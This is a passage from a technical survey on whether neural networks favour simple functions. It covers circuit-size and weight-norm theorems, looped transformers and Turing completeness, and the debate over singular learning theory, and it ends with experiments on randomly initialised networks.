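Minimising R finds a circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the smallest possible. For example, with ω = 3 and ε = 0.1, a circuit of 1,000 gates becomes a network with R of about 100, which is only guaranteed to convert back into a circuit of at most about a million gates. Jacot suspects that this worst case arises only for circuits with very irregular intermediate steps. The gap is much narrower for functions built by composing smooth ones.

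The theorem also requires Hölder continuity, which excludes sudden jumps. A step function is trivial for a circuit to compute but fails this condition, so R measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness. The networks can be as wide and deep as necessary.

The circu
it-to-network direction of the theorem uses a weighted gate count that favours parallel circuits. It counts 10,000 gates as 20,000 if they are spread evenly over 4 layers, and as 100,000 if they are spread evenly over 100. This is a mild, graded penalty on depth, but Jacot thinks the weighting is probably an artefact of the proof or of how he defines R.

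Jacot agrees that preferring small circuits is a poor substitute for preferring short programs when a program's running time far exceeds its description length, as in the unrolled loop. He does not prove that gradient descent minimises R, and leaves that to future work on training. The theorem also does not connect R with λ, so it does not directly support the claim that Bayesian learning favours small circuits.

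### Do trained networks prefer shallow computation?

Early evidence of a bias towards low depth came from classifiers. In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) trained convolutional and fully connected networks of different depths. At each layer, they averaged the network's representations of the examples in each class, then assigned every training example to the class with the nearest average. They defined a network's effective depth as the first layer where this rule made almost no mistakes.

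Once the networks were deep enough, adding more layers left their effective depth about the same. Effective depth rose when more of the training labels were random, so harder data used more layers. Galanti and colleagues note that this depth is not necessarily the lowest possible. They also trained with an explicit penalty on large weights, so the effect may not be due to gradient descent alone. Effective depth is also weak evidence of the number of gates, because it only marks the layer where the classes become separable, and the early layers may compute a lot in parallel.

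Language models behave differently. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that the ratio of effective depth to total depth stays stable as models grow. If a model used only the layers it needed, a task that took 20 layers of a 40-layer model would take 20 of an 80-layer one, and the ratio would halve. Larger models instead seem to spread the same pattern of computation over more layers. Effective depth also hardly changed when tasks were harder or when models were trained to produce long chains of thought.

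Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found some adjustment to difficulty in a more controlled test, reported in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. They gave models short family stories and asked how two of the people were related. The answer was a single word, and finding it required combining two to ten stated relations. They read off a provisional answer at every layer of models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

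Several of the larger models began to get easier stories right a few layers earlier than harder ones, while most smaller models showed little difference. Training on the task made the effect clearer, especially when the training did not have to preserve general language ability. Curth and colleagues therefore show that the depth a model uses can increase with the difficulty of the problem. However, the model still runs every layer on every story, so an early answer saves no computation, and the test does not establish whether training favoured a shallower solution over a deeper one.

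Unused layers may result from a network's architecture rather than from a penalty on computation. *DepthBench*, a benchmark from September 2026, reports that the way transformers usually combine residual connections with normalisation makes deep networks easier to train but does not ensure that every layer contributes useful computation. It also reports that other kinds of residual connection make better use of the added depth. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also finds layers that contribute little in protein models, in a pattern that varies with the architecture and the training objective. If changing the connections is enough to make unused layers useful, the fact that they were unused is weak evidence that training penalises computation.

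## Do networks that reuse their weights escape the penalty on running time?

A looped network applies one block of layers repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. Chain of thought has a similar effect because the language model runs all its layers again for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes.

Both methods remove the penalty that comes from storing every repeated step separately. Running time may still matter in other ways, because a function that small weights can compute may occupy a small share of weight space or be hard to find by training.

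### Fixed weights, many steps

A type of machine is Turing-complete if, for every computable function, some machine of that type computes it on inputs of any length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers with a fixed number of layers can compute when numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
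|---|---|
| None | Only what circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute |
| About log n | Still only that |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that programs solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) removed the need for growing precision. In its construction, the number of weights and the precision stay fixed, and only the context window, the text the network can attend to, has to grow. The window works as a queue. At each step the network reads the oldest token, which stores one memory cell, and writes a new token at the other end.

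The window limits a computation's memory but not its running time, since a window of about s tokens is enough for any computation that needs s memory cells. The simulation is slow, because t steps of a Turing machine take about t × s tokens. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), Li and Wang reduced the factor s to s^c, where c can be made as small as desired with enough attention heads and layers. With 1,000 cells and c = 1/3, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 10, apart from constants.

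Loops can replace some chain-of-thought tokens. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) shows that running a block L times per token divides both the number of tokens and the window length by L, up to a limit on L. The learned weights stay the same. The construction assumes that the network's memory already holds the input in the right arrangement.

Most of these proofs use hard attention. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses softmax attention and low precision, but its network grows with the time limit. The number of weights rises as the cube of the limit's logarithm, so going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies it by about eight. This is far less growth than unrolling requires, and nobody has shown that it is necessary. If the model can replace its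 earlier working with summaries, the network's size depends on the memory needed instead of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether any deployed model is Turing-complete. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that most proofs describe a family of models, in which longer inputs are handled by models with longer windows or higher precision. A deployed model has a fixed window, so its power depends on how the surrounding software handles text that no longer fits. Under their definitions, replacing old text with summaries gives the system a fixed amount of memory, and sliding a window over stored text gives it memory proportional to the input. More elaborate methods can make the whole system Turing-complete.

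*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length, even with chain of thought. One reason is that the signals that mark each token's position eventually repeat. Li and Wang's construction avoids this repetition by adjusting the signals as the window grows. Qiao and colleagues also prove that transformers combined with external memory and simple tools are Turing-complete.

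### Weight norm and program length

A network that can run every program need not favour short ones. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat connects program length with the size of the weights. He studies looped transformers whose context grows by one position per loop and whose weights are all multiples of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum.

Let N be the sum of the squared weights, divided by δ². Weight decay, a common training method that keeps shrinking the weights, penalises this sum. For a computable function f, the smallest N of any network that computes f satisfies

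N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The theorem also holds for other powers of the weights, with δ raised to the same power. If every non-zero weight is δ or −δ, N is simply the number of non-zero weights.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. A network with a given N has at most N non-zero weights. If we delete neurons with no incoming connections, each weight matrix has at most about N rows and N columns. The program records how many non-zero weights each row contains, then the column of each non-zero weight. The columns take about log₂ N bits per weight, and everything else takes a number of bits proportional to N. So K(f) is at most about N log₂ N, which means N is at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

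The other half turns a program of n bits into a network. Musat stores the program as a pattern of non-zero entries in a large, sparse matrix. A row counter and a column counter step through the matrix, reading one entry per loop. Another fixed set of weights then interprets the program, using the growing context as the machine's tape. The counters and the interpreter need few weights compared with the pattern, so N is about n/log₂ n.

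The logarithm arises because the position of a non-zero weight carries information. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with 10,000 non-zero entries, the choice of positions can store about 80,800 bits, or about 8 bits per non-zero entry, even if those entries all have the same value. Larger and sparser matrices store more bits per non-zero entry.

The formula becomes accurate very slowly as programs get longer. For a program of 2^20 bits (about a million), it gives roughly 52,000 non-zero weights, but the matrix Musat chooses for the proof would have about 387,000. A better choice of matrix would narrow the gap, but the theorem gives little information about the exact norm at that size.

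The formula has no term for running time, because the interpreter uses the same weights however long the program runs. A program that takes 2^40 steps needs no larger weights than one of equal length that takes 2^5. Even loading the program is slow, since reading the matrix in the example takes nearly seven million loops. Jacot's theorem, which links weight norm to circuit size, concerns networks without loops, so the two results do not conflict.

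### The best network and the typical network

Musat uses his theorem to compare two learners. The first minimises the code length of the data in bits plus the weight norm times a weight-decay coefficient. The second minimises the code length of the data plus K(f), which selects the most probable function under a prior proportional to 2^(−K). The total description length for each learner is the code length of the data plus K(f) for the function it selects. If the weight-decay coefficient is set correctly, the ratio of the first learner's total to the second's approaches 1 as the task becomes more complex.

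The correct coefficient depends on the logarithm of the best total length, which nobody knows in advance. A rough guess is enough, because guessing two million bits instead of one million only raises the logarithm from about 20 to 21.

Two totals can have a ratio near 1 and still differ by many bits. Totals of 1,000,000 and 1,010,000 bits differ by only 1%, but under the prior 2^(−K), the odds in favour of the shorter one are 2^10,000 to 1. The two learners may therefore choose functions that disagree on new inputs. The result also assumes that training finds the best possible weights.

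Musat's result for random weights is negative. He draws every weight independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow, with two possible outcomes:

- If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability that the norm stays below any fixed value falls to zero.
- If the expected number approaches a finite limit, almost every network never produces any output.

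A network stays silent unless some internal value has both a non-zero weight feeding into it and a non-zero weight connecting it to the output. If a network has a million weights and 100 of them are non-zero on average, the probability that it ever writes a symbol or halts is at most 2%. With a billion weights, the probability is at most 0.002%.

Giving each function a prior weight that falls exponentially with its smallest norm doesn't work either. There are roughly 2^K functions with complexity near K, but each one's weight would fall only exponentially in K/log K. The total would be infinite, so these weights cannot be probabilities.

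The best solution under weight decay can therefore resemble the Solomonoff choice even if the distribution over random weights does not resemble the Solomonoff prior. Musat thinks common weight priors are unlikely to reproduce the Solomonoff prior, but he has not ruled it out. A network with a large norm can still compute a simple function, and he leaves open what prior over functions such networks produce. His result also doesn't refute Bushnaq's second conjecture, which concerns the share of weight space in an architecture of fixed size.

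Running time can also affect that share when weights vary continuously, as it did for loops on Murfet and Troiani's unreliable machine. Suppose a looped network starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by the same weight w at each of t steps, and the correct final output is 1. If w = 1 + h for a small h, the output is about 1 + th. The allowed error in w is therefore proportional to 1/t, so specifying w takes log₂ t extra bits, although λ stays the same.

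Reusing weights removes the need to store each step again, but a long computation can still require more precise weights because small errors build up. A network can avoid this by restoring its internal values to exactly 0 or 1 after each step.

### Can training find the short description?

Shaw and colleagues designed a training objective that measures the length of a two-part code, which describes first the weights and then the labels. Each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, and a weight takes fewer bits to describe if it can stay uncertain.

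In their proof, extra vectors placed before the input store a program, and the other weights act as an interpreter. The network never reads the vectors beyond the end of the program, so these can stay random and add nothing to the description length. The prior over weights is a mixture of bell curves, which training adjusts. With two narrow peaks, one for each value of a bit, each bit of the program adds exactly one bit to the description length.

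With an ordinary Gaussian or uniform prior, their bound multiplies the program length by a factor greater than 1, a difficulty Bushnaq also met. If the layers don't share weights, the bound also gains a term proportional to the maximum running time.

They tested the objective on parity with a small 42-layer transformer. The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits, and the test strings had 21 to 40 bits. They trained the network from random weights and also hand-built a solution that moves along the string one position per layer and flips a stored bit at every 1.

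| Starting weights and objective | Bits to describe the weights | Bits to describe the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ordinary training | Not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random, description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built, description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified every training example correctly. The objective strongly favoured the hand-built solution, whose description was about 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights did not find it. The random-start result in the table used Adam, a variant of gradient descent. Plain stochastic gradient descent fitted the training data much worse and scored 49.6% on the longer strings.

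This failure is weak evidence that training penalises long computations. Shaw and colleagues saw similar trouble in a two-layer network that only had to copy four bits. The best run from a random start reached a total of 337 bits, compared with 99 for a hand-built solution. They suspect that the adjustable prior collapsed into a single broad peak, which makes precise weights take many bits to describe. The experiments covered only two small tasks, and better optimisation methods might succeed.

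### What limits running time in practice

Designers usually allow only a few loops. Training compute per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of loops, while the benefit of each extra loop falls quickly. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tests up to 8 loops, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) settles on 2 for large-scale training. Other looped models use 4, 16 or more than 30.

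Adding loops after training does not necessarily give a network more useful running time. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that performance falls when the number of loops differs from the number used in training. The model in *dLoop* (2026) was more stable but did not improve with more loops than it was trained on. It was trained with up to three extra loops, and it solved 79.2% of a set of school mathematics problems with two extra loops and about 78% with three, four or five.

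A limit on the number of loops, like the time limit on Bushnaq's bounded machine, does not rank the computations that fit within it. It also reflects the designers' budget more than any tendency of training to favor some functions over others.

A graded penalty could come from the difficulty of learning through many steps. To train a loop, gradient descent has to trace errors back through each pass, and the memory this takes grows with the number of passes. Some developers save memory by tracing errors through only the last few passes, but *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) finds that this makes each pass less useful. Zhou and Lu conjecture that calculations inside loops may be harder to learn than written ones, because ordinary next-token training does not directly correct the steps in between.

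Even when a looped network can learn a general procedure, training does not reliably produce one. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that some looped networks trained on binary addition stayed accurate on numbers far longer than those in training, while others failed on numbers only slightly longer. The networks had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training run.

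Context length is a separate obstacle for chain of thought. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a step-by-step search for Sudoku solutions. Models that regularly replaced their working with a summary solved very hard puzzles reliably, while models of the same size that kept all their working failed beyond a certain context length. Larger models handled longer contexts better, but raising the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Since summaries shorten the context without removing the search steps, the main obstacle in this task was the amount of text the model had to track, not the running time.

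## Does singular learning theory explain the simplicity bias or assume it?

Singular learning theory explains why Bayesian learning favors more degenerate solutions, but it does not show that those solutions are simpler. Whether they are depends on the parameter-function map, and the theory applies equally to maps where the more degenerate solutions are more complicated.

Joar Skalse raised this objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others replied, and the two sides came to agree on most of the mathematics. The post's main example contains a mistake about λ, but the objection still holds.

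### Skalse's argument

Skalse asks why a network with 500,000 weights can learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and still do well on new ones. To explain this, we have to know the network's inductive bias. For a Bayesian learner, the bias comes from the prior over weights and the parameter-function map. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any sufficiently smooth map, so we cannot learn from them which functions a particular architecture favours.

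The theory guarantees that a Bayesian learner's expected error eventually becomes small. Skalse calls this a sleight of hand, because the learner does well relative to its own prior. We can infer little from the guarantee about performance on small data sets unless that prior also suits the problems we care about.

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ is calculated from the data distribution, the prior and the map, so the theory does take the map into account. This is true, but it doesn't answer Skalse. Anyone who knows the map can in principle calculate λ for each solution, and the theorems convert those values into probabilities, but they don't restrict which solutions have low values.

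### The polynomial

Skalse's example is a learner with 15 weights that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The learner sees one training example, with input 1 and output 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considers the constant function 1 the simplest, but says that x⁴ has the lowest λ, so the learner will prefer that more complicated solution.

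We can check this by calculating λ with each function as the target, using a loss that compares outputs on many different inputs. Up to constant factors, that loss is the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. No two coefficients share a weight, so we can treat each as a separate block. The total λ is the sum of the blocks' λ values, and m − 1 adds in the same way, where m is the multiplicity.

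A block with k weights can behave in two ways:

- If its coefficient should be 0, the loss is the product of k squared weights. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = k.
- If its coefficient should be 1, the correct settings form smooth surfaces that do not cross. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

The example has five blocks, so λ = 5/2 for every function in it. For the zero function, m − 1 is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so m = 11. For the constant 1, the five-weight block contributes nothing to m − 1, which is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so m = 7.

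Comments on Skalse's post quote the polynomial with the powers in the opposite order, so that θ₁ is the constant term and the coefficient of x⁴ is the product of five weights. In that version, the zero function still has m = 11 and the function x⁴ has m = 7.

| Target function | λ, either order | m, order in the post | m, order in the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/2 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 11 |
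| x | 5/2 | 8 | 10 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 9 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 8 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 7 |

Skalse's claim that x⁴ has the lowest λ is therefore wrong. He reasoned that many directions in weight space leave x⁴ unchanged. If θ₁ = 1 and the other 14 weights are 0, we can change any one of those 14 without affecting the function. But we can't change them all together, because each of the four products must keep one factor at zero, which leaves ten weights free. The constant 1 also leaves ten dimensions free, six from the three products that must be zero and four from the product that must be 1. In both cases the data have to determine five quantities, and each adds 1/2 to λ.

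The multiplicity does make the learner favour x⁴, though. If the weights are uniform between −2 and 2, about 120 times as many settings put every coefficient within 0.001 of its value in x⁴ as in the constant function 1. Both functions fit the training example, so Bayesian learning keeps those odds. If we reverse the order of the powers, the odds become 120 to 1 in favour of the constant.

Reversing the powers thus turns a learner that favours x⁴ into one that favours 1, while λ stays at 5/2. Measuring λ on the training input alone doesn't help either, because at x = 1 only the sum of the coefficients matters, and every setting that fits has λ = 1/2.

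A smaller example gives the result Skalse wanted, in which the function that most people would call more complicated has the lower λ. A learner with one weight, θ, computes (1 − θ³)x⁴. If the target is x⁴, the solution is θ = 0, and the loss near it grows as θ⁶, so λ = 1/6. If the target is the zero function, the solution is θ = 1, and the loss near it grows as (θ − 1)², so λ = 1/2. To keep the coefficient within 0.001 of its target, θ can move by 0.1 around the first solution but only by about 0.0003 around the second.

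### A cost relative to the model

Murfet accepted that such learners exist, but replied that the learning coefficient λ and Kolmogorov complexity measure different things. Kolmogorov complexity is the amount of information needed to specify a program from nothing. The learning coefficient reflects how much more information is needed, within a given model, to improve a weight setting that is already nearly right. There can therefore be a model in which improving an approximation to x² takes little information and improving an approximation to 0 takes a lot.

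He also objected to the idea that λ measures how much of weight space a solution occupies, because that share affects only the constant term of the free energy. He is right, but this makes λ less useful for explaining generalisation from few examples, when the constant term may determine which function is favoured.

Skalse answered that the difference between the two kinds of complexity was his point. Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how a model with more weights than classical statistics recommends can generalise at all. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about large-sample formulas and about the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks, out of all such models, generalise well on the data people actually use. He said the theory's results are far from answering that.

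Murfet still sees some progress on the second question. For a single weight setting drawn from the Bayesian distribution, the expected error is roughly

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is about the lowest achievable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another quantity that the theory defines. We can therefore ask why networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduction is relevant and not trivial, but thinks that studying the parameter-function map directly is a shorter route.

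### Symmetries that only some functions have

Hoogland replied that the polynomial is a poor model of a network because its symmetries are global. Doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃ leaves the function the same whatever the weights are. Networks also have local symmetries, which exist only at some weight settings, and Hoogland expects simpler functions to have more of them.

His example is a ReLU network with one input, whose graph consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. Each kink has a position and a change of slope. If the slope changes, both numbers affect the output, and together they add 1 to λ. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the slope change is zero, so the kink can slide between its neighbours without changing the output, and it adds only 1/2. If the target had ten fewer bends, leaving the same network with ten spare kinks, λ would be about 5 lower. With a million examples, this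 difference in λ amounts to about 100 bits.

The calculation for the polynomial supports Hoogland. The polynomial's global symmetries remove ten of the 15 dimensions for every function and leave λ the same for all of them. Some solutions have extra freedom where surfaces cross, but this changes only the multiplicity. In neural networks, λ may well differ between functions.

Skalse conceded that Hoogland's claim is probably true of neural networks, but said that it depends on how a model represents its functions and that people can construct representations where it fails, as in the one-weight example. So Hoogland's reply does not follow from singular learning theory alone, because it also depends on how neural networks represent functions.

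Hoogland also pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, much as λ depends on the architecture. He conjectured that the values of λ in two model classes stay within a fixed range of each other after some increasing transformation. Skalse thought this might hold trivially, because each class has a highest and a lowest λ. A more basic difference is that two architectures need not have anything like an interpreter for each other, so they can rank the same functions in opposite orders. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, which is why Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant between them.

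### Data from a narrow network

Another commenter argued from the width of the network. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generates the data, and we train one with four. The unnecessary fourth neuron can duplicate one of the others, with the two splitting the original's output weight in any proportion, or it can be switched off, so that some of its weights can take any value. If the data come from a network that needs all four neurons, this freedom disappears.

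We can quantify this with the tanh neurons from earlier, each with one input weight and one output weight. When the target needs four distinct neurons, all eight weights matter and λ = 4. When it needs only three, those three contribute 3 to λ and a fourth that duplicates one of them adds at most 1/4, so λ is at most 3.25. With a million examples, the difference of at least 0.75 amounts to about 15 bits.

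Skalse asked whether this merely assumes that the network's bias matches the world. The commenter replied that it assumes small networks are a good model of the process that generates real data. Skalse considered the two assumptions equivalent if we also assume that networks give a lot of weight to functions that small networks can compute, and he thought this extra assumption would not be hard to justify.

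This argument is more specific than an appeal to singular models in general because it identifies a feature of networks that produces degeneracy. But simplicity here means having few neurons, so the argument supports something like a circuit prior. It does not cover a short program that needs many neurons because it repeats a calculation.

### What Skalse concedes

Skalse called his polynomial artificial and cherry-picked, and agreed that it is pathological. He thinks a low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in real neural networks. He accepts that Watanabe's theorems are true and mathematically significant, and expects singular learning theory to help explain sudden changes during training. He does not object to the theory's use of Bayesian learning, because he considers gradient descent quite similar to Bayesian learning in practice.

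Murfet said he had met people who believed singular learning theory had already explained why networks generalise, and he said Skalse was right to criticise writing that encouraged this belief.

Skalse says that simple functions occupy exponentially more of a network's weight space than complex ones, and that gradient descent acts roughly like drawing at random from the weights that fit the training data. He argues that these two claims explain generalisation without singular learning theory. The first claim relies on measured priors over functions, which correlate with several measures of complexity and do not single out one. Skalse expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small Boolean circuits, or something very close to that.

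Later work supports his emphasis on the map. Teney (2025) showed in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* that changing the activation function can control a network's bias. ReLU networks' usual preference for simple functions was near-optimal for classifying images, but other biases were sometimes better. Singular learning theory covers many activation functions, so the differences in bias between them must come from the map.

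### Limited data and imperfect singularities

Skalse's other main complaint is that the theorems concern very large samples, where inductive bias matters least. Classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation there. Its guarantee depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a learner can label in every possible way. The learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε² to be guaranteed an error rate within ε of the best achievable. If d is 500,000 and ε is 0.05, that is about 200 million examples, ignoring constant factors, and the puzzle is why 50,000 can be enough.

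Murfet replied that only experiments can show whether a large-sample formula works at a given sample size. He said the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in small models with fairly little data, but that its usefulness for large models was still an open question.

Skalse also doubts that the most degenerate points dominate in practice. He gives the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along two crossing lines and has sharp corners, so Watanabe's theorem doesn't apply. In the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, about 10% of the low-loss area (where the loss is below a small tolerance) lies in the central square where both run from −0.1 to 0.1. This share hardly changes as the tolerance shrinks. For the smooth loss x²y², the central square holds 18% of the low-loss area at a tolerance of 0.0001 and 55% at 0.00000001. The area near the crossing does come to dominate for the smooth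 loss, as the theory predicts, but very slowly.

*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* adds that a small change to the loss usually destroys an exact singularity. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. If the target moves slightly, so that the loss becomes (w₁w₂² − 0.001)², the singularity disappears and λ jumps to 1/2. At tolerances well above 0.000001, however, the two losses have nearly the same low-loss volume. A practical version of the theory would therefore measure how volume changes over the range of tolerances that the data can resolve, instead of as the tolerance goes to zero.

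### Why complex functions get little volume

One commenter doubted that Skalse's account explains the simplicity bias either, and gave an argument based on the coding theorem. Let P(f) be the share of weight space that computes f. A program can contain a description of the parameter-function map, calculate every P(f) at some finite precision, and assign each function a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. Given a codeword, it can then reproduce the function. So

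K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + K(map) + a constant,

where K(map) is the length of the shortest program for the map. Rearranging this gives

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(map) + a constant).

If the last two terms come to 500 bits, a function with a complexity of 10,000 bits can occupy at most 2^(−9,500) of weight space. Only functions with fairly short descriptions can have a large share. The commenter was unsure how to describe awkwardly shaped regions in the right number of bits. The codewords avoid this problem because they depend only on each function's share, not on where its weights lie.

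The argument applies to any map with a short description, including one that produces polynomials, so it can't explain why networks generalise better than other models. It also gives only an upper bound on a function's share, so a simple function may have a large share, a tiny one or none. For example, a single neuron of the kind that computed AND can't output 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, whatever its weights, although a very short program can. The commenter says feedforward networks are likely to have trouble with functions that involve a loop. On this view, good architectures differ from others by giving a substantial share to more of the simple functions that people need.

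For small problems, the bound may not constrain P(f) at all. A seven-bit Boolean function's output table has only 128 bits, so the function's complexity is at most slightly above 128 bits. If describing the network takes 500 bits, the upper limit on P(f) is greater than 1 for every function. The bias that Mingard and colleagues found in such networks therefore needs a more specific explanation than the coding theorem.

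The bound doesn't distinguish between the Solomonoff prior and a speed prior either. It limits the share of functions with no short program, but it sets no minimum on the weight a network gives to slow functions.

### Simple in which language?

A broader objection, from Sterkenburg, is that every computable predictor has a simplicity bias in some language, because each corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths. Likewise, any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction if we choose a suitable universal machine and suitable resource limits.

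The usual defence is that changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, but Sterkenburg notes that this constant can be as large as we like for a particular object. Suppose we have an ordinary machine and a random 128-bit table. We can build a second machine that prints the table if its program starts with 0, and otherwise ignores the first bit and runs the rest on the original machine. The table's complexity falls from about 128 bits to 1, while the original machine's programs each become only one bit longer. Both machines are universal, but the second gives half its prior to a table that looks like noise.

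Sterkenburg applies this to the seven-bit experiments, which measured complexity with a version of the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. He finds the match between the network's prior and this measure interesting and possibly significant, but he doubts that treating the measure as a stand-in for one universal simplicity prior is useful or even meaningful. He would instead ask which data suit the network's particular bias.

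The best answer is to choose the description language before looking at the network, then test whether it predicts the network's prior. A language built around a particular random table would fail that test for almost every other table. If several ordinary complexity measures agreed, the result would also be less likely to depend on one choice.

The priors differ in how fast their penalties grow. In the earlier example of a map applied 1,000 times, the extra penalty was about 10 bits under the Solomonoff prior, 20 under the speed prior and 20 million under the circuit prior. If a change of machine can shift a function's complexity by 200 bits, it can hide the difference between 10 and 20 but not the difference between 20 and 20 million. Sterkenburg's objection is therefore a much greater problem for telling the Solomonoff prior from the speed prior than for telling either from a circuit prior.

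### A circuit of fixed size

Some critics reject all three priors because training only adjusts the weights of a single circuit of fixed size and running time. They conclude that researchers should instead study how actual networks generalise.

A learner can favour short programs without searching over programs of different lengths. In *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, Bushnaq compares weight settings to programs of one fixed length. A uniform choice among these still favours simple behaviour, because behaviour that takes fewer bits to specify leaves more bits free to vary, so more of the programs produce it. Unused gates can favour small circuits in the same way.

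The reply works less well for running time. Suppose a machine always runs for a trillion steps, and a program finishes after 32. The idle steps have no adjustable bits, so finishing early does not increase the number of strings that encode the program. Finishing early leaves bits free only if each step has its own weights, as in an unrolled network, and the penalty on extra steps then resembles a circuit prior.

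The looped network that multiplies by the same weight t times comes closer to the speed prior, because its penalty is about log₂ t bits. But 20 such sensitive weights would make the penalty 20 times as large, and error correction could remove much of it.

The fixed-circuit objection is therefore correct that we can't infer a network's bias from the definition of a prior. A proof or measurement has to show that the free weights in a particular architecture produce the same bias as the prior. For the speed prior, there isn't even an informal argument for such a match, except in special cases like the loop with one sensitive weight.

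## Do randomly initialised networks favour simple functions?

Most of the standard networks that researchers have sampled favour simple functions before any training, often by enormous factors. The bias depends on the activation function, the size of the random weights and how the layers connect, and some networks lack it. Researchers cannot measure Kolmogorov complexity directly, so they use rough substitutes. Functions that score as simple on these substitutes tend to have both short programs and small circuits.

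### Counting functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran the basic experiment on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. They drew random weights up to 10^10 times, recorded the network's truth table of 128 outputs each time, and used each table's frequency to estimate P(f).

To estimate complexity, they used a version of the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. It reads the table from left to right and cuts it into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it stops being a copy of something earlier. The alternating table 0101… gives three pieces, which are 0, 1 and all the rest. The estimate is

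K_LZ = log₂ n × (pieces reading forwards + pieces reading backwards) / 2,

where n is the length of the table. With 128 entries, log₂ n is 7, so the alternating table scores 21. The two constant tables score 7 by definition.

Every function that appeared often had low estimated complexity. The frequencies had an approximate upper bound of the form P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b), where K is the function's estimated complexity and a and b are constants for a given network. The coding-theorem argument predicts a bound of this form. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights made very little difference.

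When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank r had a probability close to 1/(89r), where 89 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. This inverse proportionality between probability and rank is called Zipf's law. If it holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since even 10^10 draws reach only about the first 10^8 of the 3 × 10^38 ranks. A function that appears once in a sample may have a probability much lower than its frequency in that sample, so the researchers left such functions out of their plots of probability against complexity.

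Increasing the number of hidden layers from zero to two produced more complex functions, most likely because the smaller networks could not express them. Adding further layers shifted the distribution back towards simple functions.

### How strong the bias has to be

A preference for each simple function over each complex one may not be enough, because complex functions are far more numerous. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), the chance that a random network computes some function of complexity K is proportional to

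2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

The table compares the chance of getting some function of complexity 120 with the chance of getting one of complexity 20.

| Strength of the bias, a | Each single function of complexity 20 is more likely by | All functions of complexity 120 together are more likely by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^100 | 1 (equally likely) |
| 0.95 | 2^95 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 2^90 | about 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 2^70 | about 1 billion |

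With a = 0.7, any particular simple function is still 2^70 times as likely as any particular complex one, but a randomly initialised network almost always computes a complex function.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether this difference matters for learning in their January 2025 *Nature Communications* study of seven-bit functions. They used a tanh network with 10 hidden layers of 40 neurons, and adjusted how strongly it favoured simple functions by varying σ_w, which sets the spread of the initial weights. ReLU networks are unsuitable for this because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant, with the bias terms scaled to match, rescales the output without changing its sign, so the Boolean function stays the same.

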